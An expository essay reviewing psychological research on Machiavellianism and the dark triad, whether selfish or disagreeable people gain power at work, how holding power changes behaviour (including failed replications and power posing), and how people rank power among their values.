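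In the 1950s the American psychologist Richard Christie noticed that researchers had written much about the followers of extreme political and religious movements, but little about the leaders who manipulated them. He guessed that a good manipulator would feel little for other people, care little about conventional morality, have no serious mental illness and lack strong commitment to any ideology. To find such people, he wrote statements in the style of Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance author who advised rulers on gaining and keeping power. Christie and his colleague Florence Geis published their research in 1970.

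They called this cynical readiness to manipulate others *Machiavellianism*. Their standard questionnaire, the Mach IV, has 20 statements. One is that people should hide their real reasons for doing something unless revealing them is useful. Half the statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing that most people are basically good and kind lowers a person's score.

Each answer scores from 1 to 7, but there is no neutral option, so nobody can score a 4. Researchers then add a constant:

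Mach IV score = sum of the 20 answers + 20

Scores run from 40 to 160, and someone whose cynical and trusting answers balance scores 100. *Machiavellianism, Power, and Communication Behavior in the Creative Alternative Game* (Hazleton, 1977) reports scores for 433 American students, with men averaging about 95 and women 89. A man one standard deviation above the male average would score about 109, which means his average answer was 4.4, barely on the cynical side. A "high scorer" in an experiment may therefore be an ordinary student who is slightly more cynical than his classmates.

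A skilled manipulator who thinks the researcher could be useful to him also has good reason to say that most people are kind.

### Narcissists, psychopaths and unpleasant colleagues

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism with narcissism and psychopathy as the *dark triad*. Narcissists have a grand opinion of themselves and feel entitled to special treatment. Psychopaths are impulsive, seek thrills and feel little empathy or anxiety. In research on the dark triad, these terms usually refer to tendencies in the general population, not psychiatric diagnoses.

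Machiavellians are supposed to be more patient than psychopaths. UBC's *The Dark Triad*, a page from Paulhus's laboratory, describes them as so self-controlled that they rarely do anything openly antisocial. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* cites an experiment in which people divided money with someone else. Those who scored high on Machiavellianism gave the least when the other person could not punish them, but gave much more when punishment was possible. Psychopaths tend to disregard the threat of punishment. Still, the two traits overlap a great deal, and some psychologists doubt that they are different.

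*Disagreeableness* is a broader tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. It is the opposite of agreeableness, one of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. A surgeon who insults his colleagues to their faces is disagreeable but not very manipulative, while a Machiavellian one might be charming to anyone who could help him.

### Bargaining over ten dollars

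In Christie and Geis's best-known experiment, three people sat at a table with ten one-dollar bills on it. Any two of them could take the money as soon as they agreed how to share it, and the third would get nothing. Each group had one player with a high Mach score, one with a middling score and one with a low score. The high scorers took more than $5 on average, compared with the $3.33 each player would have received from an equal split.

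No agreement in this game is safe until the players take the money. If two of them plan to take $5 each, the third can offer one of them $6 and keep $4. The player left out can then offer the third player $5, and so on. The winner is likely to be someone who stays calm, notices who feels insecure and closes the deal at the right moment.

Geis studied how high scorers did this in a similar three-player game. According to Hazleton, trained observers counted how often players proposed, accepted, rejected and broke agreements. High scorers received more offers than the others, though they did not make noticeably more. They also tended to keep their agreements, while low scorers were more likely to break them, so at least in this game, manipulative people did not win by betraying their partners.

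In another version, each player's cards determined how fast he could move towards a prize of 100 points, and any two players could win by joining forces. When players could see only their own cards, high scorers won more points whether their cards were strong or weak. When everyone's cards were visible, high scorers did better if they had stronger cards. Hiding the cards may have made it easier for them to bluff when their cards were weak.

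Christie and Geis reviewed about 50 experiments on bargaining and persuasion to find out when high scorers had an advantage. They identified three conditions that mattered:

- people met face to face
- the rules were loose enough for them to improvise
- something irrelevant to winning could stir their emotions

High scorers paid less attention to such distractions, while low scorers tended to get carried away by the conversation. The more of these conditions an experiment met, the more often high scorers won, persuaded others or otherwise behaved as predicted:

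| Conditions present | Experiments | Experiments in which high scorers behaved as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 13 | 13 |
| Two | 12 | 7 |
| One | 13 | 5 |
| None | 11 | 0 |

Christie and Geis found the conditions by looking back over the experiments, so the table is not an independent test of them. Later research gave mixed support. Schwendiman found in 1971 that high scorers won no more money than low scorers in a three-person bargaining game, whether the stakes were high or low. But in a 1976 study, Long paid people for changing a partner's mind about a moral problem, and high scorers earned three times as much as low scorers.

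Manipulating people more often also doesn't mean manipulating them successfully. In a 1970 experiment, Geis, Christie and a colleague asked 27 students to give someone a personality test and allowed them to mislead that person. Students who scored high on Machiavellianism averaged 15.4 manipulative acts and low scorers 7.1, but none of the students could win money or power from the person taking the test.

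When real money is involved, high scorers may be less calm than Christie and Geis supposed. In *Machiavelli as a poker mate* (2016), a study of 490 online poker players, those with higher scores bluffed for larger amounts, though not more often, and were more upset when an opponent trapped them.

Most of these contests were between strangers who had no reason to expect to meet again. A player in the ten-dollar game can leave the other person with nothing and go home with the money. Someone who treated a colleague that way might need that colleague's help the following week.

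### Fourteen years in the workplace

In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested whether disagreeable people gain more power over their careers. Studying people who are already powerful cannot show this, because power may have changed their personalities. The researchers therefore used personality questionnaires that students at American universities had completed before starting their careers, and in 2018 asked the same people how much power they had at work. At least ten years had passed for everyone, and about 14 on average. They preregistered both studies.

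The first study included 457 people, of whom 318 had been undergraduates and 139 had been studying for a master's degree in business. They were about 38 years old on average by 2018. The researchers measured their power in three ways and combined the results:

- influence over important decisions
- control over subordinates, such as the ability to reward or punish them
- rank, calculated as the person's level in the hierarchy divided by the number of levels

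The second study included 214 other former students. This time, two to four colleagues of each person, 540 in total, also rated that person's influence and behaviour.

The table shows how many standard deviations power rose for each standard deviation of a trait. The plausible range is in brackets.

| Trait measured at university | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | .05 (−.04 to .14) | .02 (−.12 to .15) |
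| Extraversion | .25 (.16 to .34) | .24 (.11 to .37) |

Sociable, energetic and assertive students tended to gain more power, but disagreeable students did not. Moderately disagreeable people had no advantage over people at either extreme. The results for disagreeableness did not differ reliably between men and women, between white and other participants, or between large and small organisations. A second personality questionnaire, which 258 people in the first study had completed, gave almost the same results.

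The studies cannot rule out that disagreeable people have a small advantage or a small disadvantage in gaining power. The top of the plausible range is a correlation of about .15, which would explain only about 2 percent of the differences in power. Agreeable people gained no more power than disagreeable ones, so organisations did not keep selfish people away from power.

Disagreeableness is also not the same as Machiavellianism. Someone who was rude to everyone, including people he needed, would have scored high on the questionnaire. A smaller group of patient manipulators might have gained more power without changing the average much. Anderson and colleagues examined separate aspects of disagreeableness and found no link between any of them and power, but they did not use the Mach IV.

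### Intimidating but ungenerous

In the second study, participants and their co-workers answered 35 questions about how the participants behaved at work. Anderson and colleagues grouped the answers by four kinds of behaviour that might bring power. Dominant behaviour included intimidating others, and political behaviour included building alliances with influential people. Communal behaviour meant caring about others and helping them, and competent behaviour meant being good at the job.

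| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness | Correlation with extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | .21 | .22 | .14 |
| Political | .49 | −.09 (not reliable) | .37 |
| Communal | .36 | −.23 | .21 |
| Competent | .45 | −.11 (not reliable) | .28 |

All four kinds of behaviour were associated with having more power. Extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people did more of only one, intimidating others, and they were less generous.

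The researchers then estimated how much each behaviour contributed to the link between disagreeableness and power. To do this, they multiplied the effect of the trait on the behaviour by the effect of the behaviour on power, while holding the other behaviour constant. Dominance contributed +.114 and a lack of communal behaviour −.156. Together they come to

0.114 − 0.156 ≈ −0.04

which is close to zero. Selfish people therefore seem to gain something by frightening their colleagues and lose about as much by failing to help them. Political behaviour went with more power than intimidation did, and disagreeable people were no better at it than anyone else.

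This explanation is less certain than the finding it explains. The researchers measured personality years before they measured power, but they measured behaviour at the same time as power. People may intimidate others because they have power, and a newly promoted employee may have more favours to give. Colleagues may also assume that an influential person is competent.

### Trying for power and getting it

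Anderson and colleagues measured how much power people had gained, not how hard they had tried to gain it. Suppose 60 percent of disagreeable employees apply for senior posts and 20 percent of those applicants succeed. If only 30 percent of agreeable employees apply but 40 percent of them succeed, the result is the same:

0.60 × 0.20 = 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

In each group, 12 percent of employees get a senior post. Personality affected both who applied and whom the organisation chose, but someone who looked only at the outcome would conclude that it made no difference.

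Agreeable people may try less to gain power. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* suggests that they may suit jobs that require teamwork but sacrifice their own careers to please others. Cassar and colleagues similarly found that generous people were less willing to run for election. If the nurse who declined to be head of nursing is more generous than the colleagues who apply, the hospital has to choose from a less generous group.

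It is harder to say whether Machiavellians want power more, because researchers often treat the desire for power as part of the trait. *Machiavelli as a poker mate* describes high scorers as tending to seek control over others and status for themselves. A newer questionnaire, which Dahling and colleagues published in 2009, includes questions about wanting control and status. People who score high on it want power partly by definition, so a correlation between their scores and their desire for power would reveal little. A fairer test would compare scores on the cynical and manipulative statements alone with a separate measure of that desire, such as willingness to pay to set a stranger's earnings.

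Some Machiavellians may mainly want freedom. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* describes Machiavellians as preferring jobs with little supervision. A manipulative salesman who works alone and sets his own hours may not want to manage other salesmen.

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissism was associated with becoming a leader, but that extraversion could explain the link. Narcissists may therefore rise because they are talkative and confident, not because they are selfish. This fits Anderson and colleagues' results for extraversion.

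Landay and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples found only a weak positive link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX*, a comparison of managers and other employees, suggests that some psychopaths may become leaders by bullying people who threaten them while charming their superiors. A boss who has never seen the bullying could promote such a person.

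### Keeping power once they have it

People who charm their way into a job don't necessarily do it well. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 245 samples, O'Boyle and colleagues found that people higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy did slightly worse at their jobs. Both traits, along with narcissism, were associated with harmful conduct at work, such as theft or bullying. Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic leaders were slightly less effective than others, and Grijalva and colleagues found no overall link between narcissism and leaders' effectiveness.

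But a bad manager does not always lose his job, because poor results may take years to appear and he may be able to blame someone else for them. Anderson and colleagues explicitly leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power. Reynolds (2020), in *Selfish and combative people don’t actually get ahead at work*, also suggests this as a subject for future research.

The experiments on dominant leaders suggest that followers sometimes join together to remove a bully, though McClanahan and colleagues found that dominance helped people keep their rank. Neither result shows what happens to a patient manipulator, whose followers may not realise they have anything to resist. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's personalities before they gained power and then record how long they held it.

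### Why ruthless people seem to win

It may seem odd that so many bosses are selfish if selfishness brings no advantage. Anderson and colleagues note that people can easily think of bullies in power, and quote a journalist who worried that readers of Steve Jobs's biography would try to succeed by being unpleasant.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are nasty, and 5 percent of both nasty and pleasant employees become senior managers. The company will have 10 nasty senior managers and 40 pleasant ones. People will talk more about those 10 than about the 190 nasty employees who never became senior managers. An observer who studies only successful people may then mistake nastiness for the cause of their success, an error called *survivorship bias*. In real companies, some managers may also have become nasty only after their promotion.

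Survivorship bias could also affect Anderson and colleagues' studies. The first study excluded people who were at home with their children or worked in organisations with fewer than five employees, so a disagreeable person who had lost several jobs and gone to work for himself would not have counted as a failure. However, the researchers found that the former students who responded had similar personalities to the students who did not, which makes a large bias less likely.

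Also, few former students in their late thirties run large companies. A trait that made no difference to who became a department manager could still affect who gets the last few promotions, and a study of several hundred people would probably miss that effect.

Self-reports may also cause errors. *The Dark Side of High-Fliers*, for example, relates dark traits to how successful people feel, and narcissists may feel more successful than they are. In Grijalva and colleagues' meta-analysis, narcissists rated themselves as better leaders, but their bosses, peers and subordinates did not agree.

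Anderson and colleagues checked for this in their second study. People's ratings of their own power correlated with their colleagues' ratings at .67 for power in their department and .55 for power in the whole organisation. On average, people did not exaggerate their own power, and the results were the same when the researchers left out the self-ratings. However, the participants had chosen which colleagues to nominate, and may have avoided people they had bullied.

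### Politics and places with weak law

An employee usually needs a boss's approval to rise, but a politician needs votes from people who may never meet him. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings are not directly about electoral politics, though he suspects that disagreeable politicians also have trouble maintaining alliances. But a politician can be generous to his allies and vicious to his opponents, and his supporters may like him more for it.

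In 2016 ten Brinke and colleagues studied how virtues and vices relate to US senators' ability to win allies. They looked for signs of virtues, such as courage and wisdom, and vices, such as psychopathy, in how 151 senators behaved during speeches. They measured influence by how many colleagues supported the senators' bills. Senators who showed signs of virtue gained influence after they took on leadership roles. Those who showed signs of vice, especially psychopathy, gained none or even lost some.

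A senator's gestures are weak evidence of his character, and a Machiavellian who had practised his speeches might look courageous and wise. The study also included only people who had already won a Senate seat. Its results suggest that vice did not help senators win their colleagues' support, but they cannot show whether it had helped them get elected.

Intimidation might work better where people have less protection from it. In an American company, someone whose manager bullies him can resign, complain or quietly stop helping. Ungenerous people probably lose power largely because of such responses. If nobody could withdraw their help, the −.156 effect of being ungenerous in Anderson and colleagues' estimate might disappear, leaving disagreeable people with an advantage of about .11 from dominance.

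Anderson and colleagues compared more and less combative workplaces by asking people how harsh, selfish and suspicious their organisations were. Disagreeableness seemed to help people gain power slightly more in the combative ones, but in both studies the difference could have been due to chance. Even the harshest workplaces were in a country with courts and other employers.

A ruler who controls the police can imprison rivals who try to organise against him, and he can seize the property of anyone who leaves. He still needs some allies, such as prison guards, but he can buy their loyalty with other people's money. Under those conditions, ruthless people might well gain more power than others and keep it longer. Anderson and colleagues studied only people from American universities, so their results provide little evidence about whether this happens.

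## How holding power changes people

Anderson and colleagues found that selfish students gained no more power at work than generous ones. But someone who was generous as a student may still become selfish after a few years in charge. The historian Lord Acton made the best-known claim about this effect when he wrote that "power tends to corrupt".

Comparing managers with other employees cannot show whether he was right. Suppose 40 percent of a hospital's managers exaggerate their expenses, compared with 25 percent of its other staff. If 35 percent of the managers already did so before their promotion, the gap of 15 percentage points has two parts:

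gap = selection + change = (35 − 25) + (40 − 35) = 10 + 5

Two-thirds of the gap comes from who became a manager, and one-third from what happened afterwards. Sturm and Antonakis warn that studies of real power-holders often confuse the two, because people who are easily corrupted may seek power to profit from it.

Following the same people through a promotion helps show whether power changes them, but people also change as they get older and busier. Researchers can allow for this by comparing those promoted with similar colleagues who narrowly missed promotion, or by comparing politicians who barely won an election with those who barely lost. The cleanest method is to assign power at random, so that those who get it are no different at the start from those who don't. Psychologists have mostly done this in the laboratory, where the power is usually slight and lasts less than an hour.

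### Rewards and threats

The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the most influential theory of these changes in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They built on the idea that two systems regulate behaviour. The *approach system* makes people pursue rewards such as food, money and praise, while the *inhibition system* makes them stop and look for danger.

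A powerful person can get more rewards, and fewer people can punish her for trying. Someone without power depends on other people's goodwill and has to watch for signs of losing it. Keltner and colleagues therefore predicted that power would make people feel better, notice rewards, think quickly and act freely, while a lack of power would make them feel worse, notice threats, think carefully and hold back. In a hospital meeting, for example, the head of nursing might interrupt with a half-formed idea while a trainee rehearses a better one and never says it.

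Two recent meta-analyses tested the theory. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, and found good support for the theory. Power was more strongly related to approach than to inhibition, and it seemed to affect behaviour mainly through emotion. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), lead researcher Tyler Sabey says psychologists had previously thought of power more as something that changes how people think.

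Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 245 samples and found that holding power had two opposing effects. It made people feel powerful, which made them bolder and less inhibited, but it also directly made them more inhibited. A new head of nursing, for example, may feel free to speak her mind and still choose her words more carefully, because a careless remark could now end up in the newspaper. Feeling powerful explained people's behaviour better than actually having power did.

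A meta-analysis can combine hundreds of studies and still be wrong if many of them share the same flaw. Some of the associations may exist because bold people gain power, not because power made them bold. Journals may also have published favourable results more readily, as seems to have happened with research on testosterone and cortisol. How well the evidence supports the theory therefore depends on how researchers gave people power and whether others replicated the results.

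### How to make someone powerful for an hour

The most common method is the memory task that Leach and colleagues used. In the standard version, some participants write about a time when they could evaluate someone or control whether that person got something they wanted. Others write about a time when they lacked power, or about an ordinary day. The method is cheap, and Galinsky (2003) justifies it in *From power to action* by arguing that nearly everyone has had power at some time.

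Sturm and Antonakis think participants can guess the purpose of this method. Suppose one participant writes about being in charge, another writes about yesterday, and both then choose between acting selfishly or generously. The first can guess that the experiment is about power and may act as she thinks a powerful person would, while the second has no such clue. If the first is more selfish, the reason may be her idea of powerful people rather than any change in her. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. Asking people to play the role of boss or employee has the same problem.

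Some researchers use subtler methods, such as seating people in a high-status person's chair or having them unscramble sentences that contain words about power. Participants are less likely to guess the purpose, but independent researchers have had great difficulty replicating experiments that rely on such faint cues.

Sturm and Antonakis prefer studies that give participants real power over money. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how to divide a sum between herself and someone who has no say. Researchers can vary her power by changing how many people her decision affects or what choices she has. She doesn't know that other players have more or less power, so she can't easily guess what the researchers expect.

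If people who remember having power act more boldly than people who remember lacking it, either memory could have caused the difference. Only a comparison with a neutral group, like the shoppers in Leach and colleagues' research, can show which one did. *Low power individuals in social power research*, by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, reviews how experiments have handled this problem.

### Supervisors with and without powers

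In 1972, David Kipnis ran one of the first experiments on whether power corrupts. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), 28 business students each supervised workers remotely in a simulated task. Half of the supervisors could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, while the rest could only try to persuade them.

The supervisors with these powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16 percent). The other supervisors had no other means of influence, so they relied on persuasion every time.

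Supervisors with powers gave their workers lower ratings, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Only 35 percent of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 percent of the other supervisors. Supervisors without powers were also almost three times as likely to say that their workers made an effort because they wanted to.

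Power might gradually change how someone sees other people. A manager who offers a bonus and then sees good work may conclude that her employee works only for money. The more she relies on bonuses, the less evidence she has that he would have worked without them, and the less she respects him.

But if each group had 14 supervisors, the coffee result is a difference between about 5 people and 11. The supervisors with powers also had no higher opinion of themselves than those without. When MacLellan repeated the experiment, he found no obvious difference in how the two groups rated their workers, and supervisors with powers used them in only one of 16 attempts. His study is weak evidence against Kipnis because it was a student's pilot with even less data than the original.

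### Taking action

To test whether power makes people act, Galinsky and his colleagues sat participants near a fan that blew cold air in their faces. Nobody had told them whether they could touch it. Those who had just recalled a time when they had power were more likely to move it. In other research that Sturm and Antonakis review, powerful people were more likely to start a negotiation.

An experiment with 113 participants found that remembering either influence over others or freedom from their influence made people readier to pursue rewards. Mayiwar and Lai repeated it with 295 participants in *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* (2019) and did not find this effect. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported theirs, because the two kinds of power had again produced similar readiness to pursue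 rewards, but this would also happen if neither kind had any effect.

The fan experiment and the replication measured different things, and people may move a fan without feeling generally ready to pursue rewards. The 2025 meta-analyses give better evidence that powerful people act more freely, but they don't show that remembering an old babysitting job is enough to produce the effect.

### Seeing through other people's eyes

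In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. People who had recalled a time when they had power were more likely to draw the E as if they were reading it themselves, which made it backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people neglect other people's perspectives.

The experiment became famous, but the effect has not replicated well. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group's results leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio for a backwards E between the two groups was 0.85, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. The plausible range was 0.55 to 1.33, so a modest effect in either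 direction remains possible.

*Many Labs 3* (2016), a much larger project, tested ten well-known effects at 20 universities and online. It repeated another test from the 2006 research, in which people judged whether a colleague would recognise a message as sarcastic. The original study found that power made a difference of 0.77 standard deviations to perspective taking. With nearly 3,000 participants, the repeat found a difference of 0.03, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.10. Power had a significant effect in the predicted direction in only about one sample in 20.

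Remembering a time when they had power seems to have almost no effect on how well people imagine another person's view. Years in a powerful job might still make them worse at it, for example if subordinates stop telling their boss when she has misunderstood them. But some studies that Sturm and Antonakis cite found that power made people better at it, perhaps because a boss needs to understand the people she relies on.

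### Taking risks

Anderson and Galinsky reported in 2006 that power makes people more optimistic and more willing to take risks. In one experiment, people who felt powerful were more open about their interests in a negotiation. This openness can help both sides reach a better deal, but it also gives the other side information to exploit. The people who felt powerful took this risk because they thought it was more likely to pay off.

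In 2012, Fast and colleagues asked people factual questions and had them give a range that they were 95 percent sure contained each answer. Powerful people gave narrower ranges and overestimated how much they knew. An overconfident person overestimates her chance of success, so she may pursue promotions that she has little hope of getting. Inesi found in 2010 that power also made people worry less about losses.

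Sabey also concludes from his meta-analysis that people who feel powerful take more risks, but Anderson and Galinsky found that powerful people took fewer risks when they felt responsible for their decisions. Remembering an old job doesn't make anyone responsible for other people, whereas a head of nursing who tries a risky new rota has to explain what went wrong if it fails.

### Breaking rules

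In 2010 Lammers and colleagues found that people with power judged others more harshly for breaking moral rules but followed those rules less strictly themselves. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Dubois and colleagues reused a question from that research, asking 100 Americans who had remembered having or lacking power how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. In another experiment, 146 people imagined that their landlord wanted them to move out and said how long they would take to comply.

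On average, power had no reliable effect on either answer. The researchers then considered how easily people had remembered the event they wrote about. The table shows the difference between people who remembered having power and people who remembered lacking it, and it includes confidence results from an experiment with 97 participants. "Easy" and "difficult" mean one standard deviation above and below the average ease of remembering.

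| Outcome | Easy to remember | Average | Difficult to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (7-point scale) | +1.17 | +0.56 | −0.05 (not reliable) |
| Delay in obeying the landlord (10-point scale) | +1.65 | +0.30 (not reliable) | −1.05 (not reliable) |
| Acceptability of speeding (7-point scale) | +1.34 | +0.32 (not reliable) | −0.70 (not reliable) |

Someone who struggles to think of a time when she had power may conclude that she isn't powerful. If so, the task would fail with people like her, which Lammers and colleagues suggest could explain some failed replications.

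The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments support it only weakly. In three of them, people answered the other questions before researchers asked how easy the task had been, so their answers may have influenced each other. A fourth experiment avoided this problem by asking people for either two or eight examples. It supported the explanation but measured only confidence. To test whether ease matters for breaking rules, researchers would have to predict the pattern in advance and find it in a much larger sample.

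### Being generous

Temporary power may make people slightly less helpful or generous, but the average effect could easily be zero. In the meta-analysis *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 105 results, adjusting for the share of women in each sample. People with power were 0.09 standard deviations less helpful or generous than others, with a plausible range from 0.28 less to 0.10 more.

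The results behind this average varied widely. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power did more than status to increase helpful acts that did not raise the helper's own status. In a 2001 experiment, Chen and colleagues assessed whether people mainly cared about others' needs or kept count of favours given and received. They then gave some of them a cue of power by seating them in a high-status person's chair, and had everyone divide a set of tasks between themselves and an absent person. The cue led people who cared about others' needs to take on more of the work, and those who kept count to leave more of it for the other person.

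### Power posing

The idea that standing like a powerful person brings the benefits of power reached a much larger audience than any of this research. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or cramped ones. They reported that two minutes of expansive posing made people feel more powerful and take more risks, and that it raised their testosterone and lowered their cortisol.

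Ranehill and colleagues repeated the power posing experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their willingness to take risks were no different. In *Embodying Power* (2016), a preregistered experiment with 305 participants, Garrison and colleagues also varied whether people looked straight ahead or at the floor. Neither posture nor gaze affected whether people gambled, and those in expansive poses felt slightly less powerful. FORRT's database of replications lists another failed replication, by Ronay and colleagues, in its entry *Power Posing*.

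Amy Cuddy's *State of the science* defends the research and cites dozens of later experiments with nearly ten thousand participants in total. Posture may well affect how people feel, although some of the difference may arise because hunching makes people feel worse rather than because standing tall makes them feel better. The evidence for the claim about hormones is much weaker. Even if a pose did raise testosterone a little, that might not affect risk taking, since a far larger rise had no clear effect on it in the trial with 1,000 Canadian men.

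### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Chen's results suggest that power may not change everyone in the same direction. Sabey compares power to caffeine, in that it strengthens tendencies a person already has. On this view, power reveals a person's character, and Acton was wrong to expect it to generally make people worse.

Suppose three people would normally give a stranger £2, £5 and £8 out of £10. If power corrupts, they might give £1, £4 and £7. If it strengthens their existing tendencies, they might give £1, £5 and £9, which leaves the average at £5. An average effect near zero, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' model, could therefore mean that power causes large changes in individuals that cancel out, or that it has no effect. To tell which, researchers need to measure people's tendencies before giving them power, then see whether power makes the differences between them larger.

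In 2012, DeCelles and colleagues tested whether the effect of power depends on *moral identity*, the extent to which people see being moral as part of who they are. They surveyed working adults and ran an experiment with students. Feeling powerful was associated with less selfish behaviour among people with a strong moral identity and more selfish behaviour among those with a weak one, apparently because the latter were less likely to notice that a decision had a moral side.

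This is good support for the view that power reveals character, but the survey cannot separate the effects of holding power from differences in who gains it. DeCelles and colleagues also used the memory task, in which participants recall a time they had power. A student who thinks of herself as moral may remember being a kind boss and act accordingly, while someone with a weaker moral identity may remember enjoying his power over a younger brother. Their behavior would then reflect different memories rather than different responses to the same experience of power.

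Bendahan, Antonakis and two colleagues (2015) put people in charge of dividing real money between themselves and their followers, and gave some of these leaders more power than others. Leaders could increase their own earnings by reducing the group's total payout. Those with more power did this more often, even though it violated norms about how a leader should behave. Leaders with both a lot of power and high baseline testosterone behaved worst.

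Because the researchers decided who had more power, selection cannot explain why powerful leaders took more. This is better evidence for Acton than anything based on memories. But people can behave worse with power without becoming worse people. A clerk with no access to the safe may be as dishonest as the manager who has the key, but only the manager can steal from it. The experiment shows that power led to more selfish decisions, but not whether it changed what the leaders wanted.

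The result for testosterone is less certain. The researchers varied power but only measured the hormone, so something else about those leaders may have made them greedy.

Power's effects depend on the rules around it as well as on character. In a study by Pitesa and Thau, powerful people made investment decisions whose risks fell partly on others. They tended to favour themselves, but less so when they had to justify how they had reached their decisions. A hospital should choose its managers carefully if power reveals character, and check their expenses if power mostly creates opportunities. Pitesa and Thau's finding suggests that checks help even after a selfish person has got the job.

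### Stress, health and daily life

Becoming head of nursing brings more responsibility, but it doesn't necessarily harm a person's health. *Leadership Is Associated with Lower Levels of Stress* (Sherman et al., 2012) found that leaders had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and reported less anxiety than non-leaders. Leaders in more powerful positions were less stressed than other leaders, apparently because they felt more in control.

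Calm people may be more likely to become leaders or to stay in the job, so the study doesn't show that leadership relieves stress. In a small 2006 experiment on emotions, Berdahl and Martorana avoided this problem by randomly choosing who would lead a discussion of a controversial issue. The leaders reported more happiness and interest, while people with little power reported more discomfort and fear. But leading one discussion has few of the burdens of running a hospital, so the results may not apply to people in demanding leadership jobs.

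Holding the highest offices may shorten people's lives. *Do Heads of Government Age More Quickly?* (Olenski et al., 2015) compared elected leaders in 17 countries with runners-up who never held the office. With age and sex accounted for, the winners lived about 2.7 fewer years after their last election, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 4.8 years. The runners-up had also sought the office, so the difference can't be due to the kind of person who runs for it.

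Winners and runners-up may still have differed in other ways, such as their health at the time of the election. The study also cannot show whether office shortens lives through stress, assassination or something else. The result has little relevance for most managers, because a prime minister faces crises and public hostility that a head of nursing doesn't.

A field experiment, described by its researchers on an LSE blog, followed 108 managers for ten working days. On half the days, the managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful, and on the others they did a neutral one. The study compared each manager's days with one another, so differences in character between managers can't explain the results. On days when they felt powerful, managers treated people worse. They also felt that others were ruder to them, which left them less able to relax in the evening.

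The managers' own reports cannot show whether colleagues really were ruder on those days. Someone who feels powerful may expect more deference and take offence at an ordinary remark, or her colleagues may be responding to her rudeness. Either way, feeling mistreated is a downside she probably did not include in *C* when she applied for the job.

### Whether power creates a taste for more

If the approach theory is right, power should make people want more of it, because powerful people pay more attention to rewards. They should notice the next promotion sooner and worry less about failing to get it. Kipnis argued in 1976 that people who use power repeatedly develop an inflated opinion of themselves, which could make them feel they deserve more power.

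The most direct evidence does not support the idea that having power makes people want more of it. In experiments by Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, autonomy reduced the desire for power, while influence over others left it unchanged. But the experiments relied on participants' memories, and recalling one experience may not have the same effect as ten years in office.

Many powerful people keep seeking more power, partly because promotion selects for people who want it. A regional manager who wants to run the company probably wanted power before she got her current job, while colleagues who were content with less stopped applying for promotion years ago. Because this selection happens at each round of promotion, the top of an organisation could be full of people who always want more power, even if holding power never made anyone want more of it.

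Pikulina and Tergiman's game could provide a better test. Researchers could let a random half of the players set strangers' earnings for free over several weeks, and then ask everyone how much they would pay to set the earnings of someone new. The stranger would have to be new because people often dislike giving up what they already have, which is different from wanting more. If the experienced players offered more than the others, having power would have increased their desire for it. If they offered less, they might have had enough of it or discovered that they didn't like it.

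## Where power ranks among people's values

Many people say they don't particularly want power, and when researchers ask people in different countries which values guide their lives, power usually ranks last. This low ranking seems to explain why so many people turn power down, although the surveys cover only some kinds of power, and people may need power to get the things they value more.

### Ten values in a circle

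The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations. By this definition, wanting to be in charge at work, at home and at the tennis club might be a value, but wanting to run one particular hospital ward is not.

Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's needs as living creatures, the demands of dealing with each other, and the needs of groups. He arranges them in a circle:

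- power: status, and control over people and resources
- achievement: success by society's standards
- hedonism: pleasure
- stimulation: excitement and novelty
- self-direction: independent thought and action
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature
- benevolence: the welfare of people one knows well
- conformity and tradition, which share a segment: obeying social rules, and respecting customs
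- security: safety and stability, which brings the circle back to power

People can often pursue neighbouring values together. Someone who works hard for professional success, for example, may also gain authority. Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict, and power lies opposite universalism and benevolence. Schwartz reports that researchers have found this structure in samples from 67 nations.

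The Schwartz Value Survey has four items for power: social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. It defines social power as control over others and authority as the right to lead or command. The psychologist Milton Rokeach's earlier survey, on which Schwartz drew, did not cover power properly.

### From ratings to priorities

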